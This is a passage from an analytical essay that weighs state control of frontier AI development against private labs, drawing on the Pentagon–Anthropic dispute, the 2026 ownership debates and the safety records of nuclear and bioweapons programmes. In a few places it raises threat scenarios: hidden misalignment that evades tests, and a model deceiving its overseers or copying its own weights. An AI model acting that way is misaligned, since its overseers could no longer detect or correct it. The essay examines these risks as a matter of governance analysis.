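Kokotajlo's explanation for the White House's involvement is that a president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knows the secret will probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president can't judge the safety case alone, and each expert brought in to help could leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that the small group in on the secret believed to be aligned.

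Private ownership does not protect against secrecy if the president helps a company keep its secrets. A state programme would be secret from the first day, with criminal penalties for disclosure, and researchers would still be bound by that secrecy after leaving for other jobs.

Defenders of secrecy reply that openness also helps rivals and terrorists, and that announcing each advance may frighten other countries into going faster. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn of the project through spying even if the American public did not. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while its managers were hiding it from Congress.

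Defenders of secrecy are right that model weights and instructions for making weapons should be protected, but a reviewer can read test results, or question a model under supervision, without getting a copy of either. Kokotajlo estimated that publishing the safety case and letting outsiders study the models would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. The range is a guess, but if only a few dozen people are doing the work inside, a few hundred outsiders would be enough to reach the low end. The harm from secrecy therefore depends on how much a programme classifies beyond what a thief could use. Agencies usually classify too much, because officials get into trouble for leaks and almost never for needless secrecy.

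### The state as its own regulator

When a government regulates an AI company, the inspectors and the developers have different bosses, but in a government-run programme the same president could appoint both the head of the project and the head of the agency that inspects it. The US Justice Department has long held that executive agencies generally cannot sue one another, because they all answer to the president. Members of the public would also struggle to sue, because federal law bars many damages claims over officials' policy judgments, and the decision to train a risky model would probably count as such a judgment.

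AI laws also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest such law any major government has passed, but *Article 2* excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption depends on the system's purpose, and under *Recital 24* it applies whether a public or a private body carries out the activity. A defence ministry that trained a system only for cyber operations would be exempt, and so would a company that built the same system for the ministry. But a state laboratory that offered a chatbot to European consumers would have to comply.

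Many frontier systems would have both military and civilian uses, and the EU AI Act still covers the civilian ones. But Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A company loses that exemption once it starts selling the system, but a state programme doesn't need sales, so it could do its most dangerous work at the research stage and release nothing for years.

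The military exemption may be narrower than it looks. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that EU case law and other statutes might limit it, and that officials will struggle to tell national security from ordinary public security, which includes most police work. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national security purpose did not by itself exempt governments from EU privacy law when they ordered telecoms companies to hand over data. These limits would do little to restrain an American programme that stayed in the United States.

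American states have even less power over a federal programme. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Under the US Constitution, however, a state cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not make army bases and other federal sites obtain state air pollution permits. Congress changed the law the following year to require federal sites to obtain them. California would need similar permission from Congress to require incident reports from a federal AI laboratory.

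US states have more power over federal contractors than over the federal government itself. They can often apply ordinary laws to contractors, provided those laws don't single out federal work or obstruct it. A joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner predicted might therefore remain under some state rules, though there would probably be years of legal dispute over which ones.

Congress could write safety rules for the programme itself, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee all the design choices that affect safety. It also argues that trusting the executive branch to govern its own AI in good faith would be unwise. It proposes that officials should need congressional approval before using AI in certain high-risk areas.

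Supporters of state control can answer that American AI companies had no strict regulator in 2026, so a state takeover would not remove one. Congress could hold budget hearings on a state programme, send in auditors and cut off its money, but it does not have the same control over a private laboratory. It has also separated the promotion of a technology from its regulation before, in nuclear power. A state programme would probably have weaker supervision than a well-regulated company, but it could have stronger supervision than companies that police themselves if members of Congress had the information and the will to use their powers.

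### Delay as a political failure

Delay costs a company money, but it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime, as OpenAI did during its two-week pause in 2026. A state that founded a programme to beat China would have promised only a lead, and every week of delay would shorten it.

Officials also wouldn't know how long their lead was. Estimates of a rival's progress come from intelligence agencies, which take more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. A company can at least try its competitors' public products. If the Chinese programme were also secret, the president would have to weigh a visible safety problem against the threat from a rival whose progress was hidden, and could always find a reason to suspect the rival was closer than it seemed.

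Forethought, a research organisation, warned in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder for a project created partly to build AGI before China does, even if it had a bigger lead than separate companies would have had. That time is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to threaten human survival and work on safety and governance is most valuable.

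The best answer to this objection is that a larger lead can also allow a project to pause without losing its place. If five companies are within weeks of one another, none can stop for long without falling behind. A merged project a year ahead of China could study its most capable model for months and still finish first. Forethought accepts that a bigger lead would reduce the pressure to race, but doubts that centralization would reliably produce one. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might merge its own companies in response. Even a real lead helps safety only if somebody is prepared to use it to pause, and committing to that is much easier before the project starts than when success looks a few months away.

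### Overriding a developer's own limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. They later negotiated over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

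In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree to the Pentagon's demands. His officials warned that they might otherwise label the company a supply chain risk. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to get wider authority to use its products without its approval (Associated Press, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

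The Pentagon chose the supply chain risk label, which restricted its own use of Claude and stopped contractors from using the model in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge noted that Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential, only days before he treated it as a threat. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The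 majority held that the department had enough grounds to consider continued reliance on Claude a security risk.

The two limits restricted how people use a model and would not have made Claude better aligned. But a developer that isn't sure how its model will behave has a safety reason to keep it out of weapons that choose their own targets. "All lawful purposes" is a loose standard for a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate.

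Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and other customers. Refusing did it serious harm, but it got a hearing. In a government-run programme, an employee would have had to make the same refusal, and the secretary could have replaced them that day.

The government's reply has some merit. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander can't rely on a tool if its maker may withdraw permission to use it, and many people would rather have elected officials than company executives decide how an army fights. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a government that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it.

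State control moves the final decision from the developer to officials, which makes AI safer only when the officials are more careful. Companies can drop their own limits when those limits become expensive, and officials can use their powers to make a developer more cautious, as they did when they temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The case that state control is safer

Supporters of state control often start by comparing AI to nuclear technology. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) recounts one such argument, made in May 2026 by Taimur Baig, chief economist at the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist. States control nuclear technology because the same physics can power a city or destroy one. Baig and Annett argued that AI may deserve similar treatment if it could help someone wreck a power grid or design a lethal pathogen.

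A state can guard the data centres that the next frontier model needs, though it cannot contain existing models. Khanna objected that AI, unlike a reactor, cannot be fenced off because its code and know-how have already spread to millions of laptops, but he accepts that the comparison works best for frontier models. He also objected that nationalised laboratories might build safer AI but would probably also build slower and less capable AI. For anyone whose main fear is that capabilities are outrunning safety, that is a reason to support nationalisation.

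A merger would also end the race between domestic companies. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't, even if both companies' managers would have preferred to wait. Forethought gives several reasons why ending this race might help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic even pledged a slowdown together in September 2026, though neither could make a third company join them.

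A single programme could also apply one set of safety rules. At present each company decides how closely to monitor its models and when a warning sign is serious enough to stop, so everyone's safety depends partly on the least careful company. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose four companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model, their failures are independent, and one failure is enough for a catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure is

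1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent

On these figures, a merged project would be safer even if it were three times as likely to fail as any one of the companies. But companies that train their models in similar ways and hire each other's staff will probably share some blind spots. If they all failed in the same circumstances, the total risk would be only 5 per cent, and the merged project would have to be as careful as a single company to match it. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between. A merger would also spread any mistake in the common rules to the whole effort and leave fewer outside experts to notice it.

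The last advantage is the power to stop all domestic work at once. To halt several private companies, a government needs a law, an emergency power or their agreement, and a company might keep training while it fought the order in court. The head of a single programme could stop every training run in a day. Such an order wouldn't stop laboratories abroad or people who had already downloaded a capable model. A licensing law could give the government much the same power without public ownership, if Congress passed it before the emergency.

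### Protecting the weights in one project or several

Theft of model weights can undo most of these advantages. The thief can remove the model's safeguards. If the thief is a rival, the country also loses the lead it might have used to pause development, and a government order to halt domestic work won't stop the rival.

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes five security levels for protecting AI models, taken from a study by RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 keeps out hobby hackers, while level 5 has to withstand the best spy agencies, which may have more than a thousand specialists and can spend years on one operation. Some specialists attack the network while others recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model. Sella Nevo, the study's lead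 author, told AI Frontiers that a project needs level 5 only if it is critical to keep such an attacker out. A programme meant to give the United States a decisive lead over China would meet that condition.

A state has several security advantages over a company. It already runs guarded buildings with computers cut off from outside networks, and it can investigate suppliers and staff more thoroughly. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. It also monitored its staff for unusual behaviour.

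Any merged project risks losing researchers, and strict vetting could worsen the loss. A standard background check can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. But Nevo expected the strictest rules to apply only to small groups, because most work at an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

The biggest difference is that a state could keep its best model offline, while a company has to connect its models to the internet to earn money from customers. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, and a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers. Keeping a model offline would make it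 more secure, but it would also reduce outside scrutiny, because outside researchers could not test the model over the internet.

Forethought compared the security of one merged AI project with that of several separate ones. The merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and direct help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weak points become more numerous as people and buildings are added, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could have more of them. The government could also protect separate companies by supplying security or requiring it by law. Companies would have good reason to meet even a very demanding standard because so much money is at stake in AI.

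Forethought reached no firm view on whether a merger would make theft less likely overall, but expected it to protect better against weaker thieves than against China. That seems right, since a government takeover of the laboratory would give a rival state a strong reason to try harder but give a criminal gang little reason to.

### The ownership debate of 2026

The American debate about public ownership in 2026 was mostly about who should profit from AI, though it also included safety arguments. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026) that the public should share the wealth AI creates because companies had built it from humanity's collective writing, art and research. On safety, he argued that the government could use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions.

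The bill Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced that month would collect the shares through a one-time tax and place them in a fund worth about $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026). The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and once confirmed by the Senate, they would vote the shares. Sanders said the public must be able to "slow it down". Half the votes would be enough to block a dangerous proposal before shareholders or the board, but not enough to order a safety study if the other half objected. Decisions about individual training runs might never come to a vote.

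The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders shared Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but doubted his method. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argued that a government that owned half of an AI company would gain from weaker rules and faster sales. They pointed to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the fund has not made those companies greener, and Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

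They preferred to tax data centres' energy use and to set up a public option, meaning publicly run models that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example was Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers built on public supercomputers. It performs well below the frontier but is far more transparent. This arrangement has a safety advantage because the government does not come to depend on the profits of the companies it regulates. But a public model that trails the frontier gives the state little control over frontier development.

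*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) argues for full public ownership of the two companies if investors abandon them. It argues that they might never become sustainably profitable, because frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and face cheap competitors only a few months behind. Under its proposal, the government would run their research like a national laboratory and their data centres like public utilities. Investors had not abandoned either company by December 2026.

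They argued that their proposal would improve safety because Congress could oversee the work, the models could be open to inspection, and the laboratories could stop duplicating each other's huge training runs. They also wanted to stop pursuing AGI and build useful tools instead. Such a laboratory would be almost the opposite of a Manhattan Project. Most of its safety would come from openness and from leaving the race, and a government that seized the companies to beat China would presumably have no interest in either.

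In a June 2026 essay, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected every form of state ownership, mainly on economic grounds. He argued that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who share control of companies end up choosing winners, and companies then work to please those officials. He thought the United States would lose its technological lead as a result. He also feared for free speech, because a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' output. The Trump administration had already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

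Catastrophic risk hardly appears in the essay. Thierer and a colleague, Nicholas Thielman, have also opposed state control when it is proposed for safety reasons. Their R Street Institute paper *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published in September, opposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Another of their R Street papers, *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), described the tax behind Senator Sanders's wealth fund as falling on gross receipts, which would take money the companies need to reinvest. This part of their economic case is weak because the senator's office describes a payment in shares, which would dilute the existing owners but leave the companies their cash.

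Thierer presents his most useful argument for safety as an economic one. He quotes Alfred Kahn, an economist who later ran the board that set American airline fares and routes, and who had observed that officials responsible for an industry's performance come under constant pressure to protect its companies, and gradually confuse the companies' interests with the public's. Officials in charge of a national AI project would be under the same pressure. Sanders and Schneier disagree with Thierer about markets, taxes and the purpose of government, but they expect public shareholding to have the same effect. All three think a state with a stake in AI companies will be a poor judge of them.

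Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add to the safety argument against state control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They recommend making society more resilient to AI-assisted attacks instead of giving governments exceptional powers, such as the power to restrict what companies release. Better-defended computer networks, for example, would help no matter who built the attacker's AI. Resilience is a less convincing answer to loss of control, because a system far more capable than its overseers might find weaknesses that no human attacker would.

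### Which risks depend on who builds the AI

The table compares a single state programme with several lightly regulated companies, which is roughly what the United States had in late 2026. If the companies were well regulated, the state programme's advantages would be smaller and its disadvantages larger.

| Risk | Effect of state control | What could change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't make sure a very capable model is aligned | None; common to all developers | Better alignment research |
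| Tests fail to reveal hidden misalignment | None; common to all developers | Better ways to measure a model's goals |
| A larger model has unexpected abilities | None; common to all developers | Smaller steps between models |
| Outside reviewers and the public don't hear of warning signs | Worse | Classifying weights but publishing safety evidence |
| The developer supervises itself | Worse | An inspector who doesn't answer to the president |
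| Leaders treat delay as defeat | Worse | A commitment, made in advance, to use the lead for safety |
| Officials override the developer's safety limits | Worse | Limits written into law |
| Domestic companies cut corners to beat each other | Better | Rival teams inside the project |
| The least careful company endangers everyone | Better | A mistake in the common rules |
| Criminals or weaker states steal the weights | Probably better | Connecting the model to the internet |
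| A leading rival state steals the weights | Unclear | How much harder the rival tries |
| Nobody can stop all domestic work quickly | Better | Leaders who are unwilling to give the order |

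## What does the safety record of earlier state programmes show?

No state is known to have run a frontier AI programme, so claims that such a programme would hide its mistakes or supervise itself badly are predictions. But states have run other secret and dangerous programmes for more than eighty years, and historians have read many of the files. They can often tell what the people in charge didn't know, who could have objected, whether anyone stopped the work, and who was hurt.

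### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb fused enough of them, the energy might heat the surrounding air until nuclei fused there too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

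Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, described what happened next in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the laboratory's director, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the meeting with Compton to 1943, but Bethe's date fits better because Oppenheimer was already running Los Alamos by that summer.

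Emil Konopinski later made a fuller calculation, and he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. They compared how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. For each nitrogen nucleus, the gain per second is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, and v is their relative speed. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds at a given temperature. One fusion releases up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy), which the formula halves because two nuclei take part.

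Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, in which nuclei fused every time they touched. At about 100 billion degrees, each nucleus would then gain roughly 1.3 MeV every millionth of a second. But hot air also contains free electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes, carrying energy away. The loss was larger than the gain at every temperature they considered, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 100 billion degrees the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain.

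A fission bomb reaches about 100 million degrees, roughly a thousandth of the temperature needed to ignite the air. To start a self-sustaining reaction, it would also have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that higher temperature. That would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material, and the first test bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. The electrons in a ball of air that large would also lose extra energy to the light passing through it. The three physicists concluded that a spreading reaction was unreasonable to expect, but they could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wanted better experiments.

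The public learned of the scare in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He reportedly told her that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, and that he had set a limit on the acceptable risk. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe rejected the idea of a limit, saying that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to calculate. He thought Compton had stayed worried because he never saw the calculations. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

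Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue work on the bomb while physicists studied the danger, because they feared that Germany would build one first. To their credit, they took a remote chance of catastrophe seriously and gave the question to the people best able to answer it, who got it right. But everyone who could object was already working on the bomb. The test went ahead based on earlier calculations. LA-602 came a year later, and the government kept it classified until 1973.

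The planners took much less care over an ordinary danger, radioactive fallout. They tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 without warning people living downwind, and measured the fallout in only a few places. Later studies estimated that it probably caused several hundred cancers.

### Two deaths from one plutonium core

Los Alamos physicists needed to know how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. They measured this by hand, moving neutron-reflecting material closer to a plutonium core until the reaction had almost started. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a core, alone and late at night, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* (2014). He dropped a brick onto the pile and the chain reaction began. He took the pile apart with his hands and died within 25 days,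 according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014).

The laboratory then tightened its rules and required at least two people to be present, but let staff continue the experiments by hand. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was holding two halves of a beryllium shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* quotes an account of a blue light and a wave of heat as the halves came together. Slotin knocked them apart, probably saving the others in the room, and died nine days later. Los Alamos switched such experiments to remote control only after this accident.

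Physicists understood the danger well in both cases. They called the experiments "tickling the dragon's tail", and Enrico Fermi reportedly warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing them. The war was over by the time of the second death, so no deadline explains it. Skilled people had done these dangerous experiments many times without harm, and nobody with the authority to stop them thought it urgent to do so.

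### A regulator with something to sell

After the Second World War, Congress gave atomic energy to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage a nuclear power industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these three jobs were incompatible in a single agency. They attribute much of the hurry to develop nuclear power to fear of losing what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

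The conflict showed almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a new design that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

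Murray was worried enough to tell the chairman of the responsible congressional committee what the panel had found. The AEC offered the committee a copy of the report only if it promised confidentiality, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. The permit required the utilities to settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting "might delay a very important program". In 1966, three years after the reactor started, a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and very little radiation escaped.

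Congress considered splitting the AEC after the 1956 vote, but committee staff advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts, a problem an AI regulator would also face. Congress instead passed a law in 1957 that made the safety panel permanent, required it to publish its reports on licences, and required public hearings on reactors.

Those reforms could not make the AEC look for evidence of safety problems. In the late 1960s its experts realised that a melting core might break through the containment building. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested. The AEC was building a reactor to test them, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, over the objections of its regulatory staff.

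In small experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers let the water leak out of an electrically heated model reactor core, then injected emergency coolant. About 90 per cent of the coolant flowed out through the same leak without reaching the core. The result was alarming, but it did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model was 9 inches long, against 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways. The US Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the result from the public, and even from its congressional oversight committee, because the agency was seeking support for the breeder reactor and was under pressure to license plants faster.

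News of the tests got out anyway, and the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling that took up 135 days. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, testified that he had expected no sympathy inside the nuclear establishment. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), he was surprised to find that staff at government laboratories held similar views. The public learned of the staff's doubts only because outsiders forced a hearing. A classified AI programme would have no such hearing unless Congress required one and cleared people to attend.

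President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of its two successors to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, and another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over development and weapons. The NRC traces its founding to criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest. Another reason was the hope of licensing plants faster, which was part of why Richard Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency during the 1973–74 energy crisis.

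Walker and Wellock also credit the AEC with careful rules, which its regulatory staff often imposed against the industry's wishes. The split did not prevent the next serious accident. In 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together. A regulator can therefore miss warnings even when its independence removes one reason for ignoring them.

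### A deliberate release, and an outside board forty years later

The 1974 law left the weapons plants without an outside regulator. One of them, Hanford in Washington state, had already put its neighbours at risk in secret. In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Hanford's operators deliberately released radioactive material so that the US Air Force could test instruments for detecting plutonium production from the air.

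Plutonium plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid, which releases radioactive gases, including iodine-131. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so operators normally stored the fuel for about three months first, which left less than a thousandth of it. For this experiment they waited only 16 days, which left a quarter, and they turned off the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Walker and Wellock put the release from the Three Mile Island accident at less than 20 curies. The weather was worse than planned and kept much of the experiment's plume near the ground.

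People downwind learned of the experimental release of iodine in 1949 only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of Hanford records under pressure from journalists and campaigners. The harm it did is hard to measure because Hanford's ordinary operations released around 90 times as much iodine, most of it in 1945. A government-funded study of 3,440 people who had been children in the area found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, though critics thought the dose estimates too uncertain to settle the matter. The experiment is still troubling because the operators understood the hazard and released the iodine deliberately, and the people exposed had no chance to object since they had not been told.

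Congress did not create an independent outside overseer for the nuclear weapons plants until September 1988, when it established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history the Library of Congress wrote for the board, attributes the delay to the arms race, which had made secrecy and putting production before safety seem legitimate. By the late 1980s, the race was winding down, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had frightened the public, and evidence of damage at the plants was mounting.

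Even then, members of Congress and officials feared that a full regulator could hold up weapons production, and some called the idea "unilateral disarmament". So Congress gave the board power to investigate, demand documents and hold public hearings, but no power to order changes. It can issue formal recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject but must answer. Even so, Offenhauer found that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades.

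The arrangement depends on officials cooperating and on presidents filling the board's seats. In the summer of 2026 the board's chair complained to Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Only one of the five members remained in August, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the anti-nuclear site nuclear-news. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations. The Department of Energy, which the board oversees, also runs the Genesis Mission.

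### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and people began dying. The laboratory was preparing anthrax as a weapon, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had signed. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on meat from infected animals. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later defected, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it.

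At least 66 people died. For the first few days, doctors did not know what disease they were treating. A local pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax at an autopsy on 10 April, eight days after the leak. The authorities then handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. An immediate warning would probably have saved lives, since antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, but it would also have revealed the weapons programme.

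The KGB confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and a colleague, Lev Grinberg, hid notes and tissue samples. These showed chest damage typical of people who had inhaled spores, which tainted meat would not explain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, took a team to the city that year. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way that day.

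After the accident, the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it during the 1980s. Outsiders took 13 years to establish the cause, even though the accident had killed dozens of people. An AI failure inside a classified programme might leave much less evidence. If a model deceived its overseers or copied its own weights, the only trace might be in logs that the programme controlled.

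### Why the US Navy did better

American naval reactors are the best evidence that a secret military programme can be safe. The Navy says its nuclear ships have travelled more than 170 million miles since its first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955, without a reactor accident that harmed anyone or the environment. Much of the supporting detail is secret, but congressional auditors who examined the programme's land sites in 1991 found no significant deficiencies.

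The Soviet navy used similar technology under similar pressure, with much worse results. A coolant failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people near Vladivostok in 1985. Both navies worked in military secrecy and raced a rival, so these factors can't explain the difference.

Observers usually credit the Navy's reactor safety record to the organisation that Admiral Hyman Rickover built and ran for more than thirty years. It designs the reactors, trains the crews and remains responsible for each reactor until its disposal, so it cannot pass hidden design faults on to another organisation. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, preferred proven designs, and placed representatives in shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him. His successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to still be in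 office when their decisions go wrong. The Navy also had a strong reason to avoid a serious accident, because it could have closed ports to its ships.

Rickover's organisation largely regulates itself, and neither the NRC nor the weapons safety board has authority over it. This weakens the claim that a state cannot supervise itself, though the example may reflect Rickover's unusual demands more than self-regulation in general. The AEC had the same formal freedom but used it very differently.

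The Navy's submarine Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963 with all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed, which let in seawater and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew could not blow the water out of the ballast tanks fast enough, probably because ice had blocked the air system. The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive and within months created SUBSAFE, a set of rules for keeping water out of submarines and for surfacing if water gets in.

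SUBSAFE covers only the parts that matter for those two purposes. For each part, the builder must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning measurements, test results or records that somebody else can check. An engineer's confidence does not count as evidence. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority sets the requirements, so a manager who is running late cannot waive them. A third group checks that the builder has met the requirements. The submarine may not go to sea without certification, and auditors keep checking it afterwards.

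The United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes the crude submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. The checks also failed for three decades to catch a metallurgist who falsified strength tests on steel castings at a foundry that supplied the Navy. Even so, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 cited SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme as examples for NASA, whose managers had let schedule pressure weaken their attention to safety. The board was impressed by the Navy programmes' independent technical authority and by how actively their leaders sought out bad news and minority opinions.

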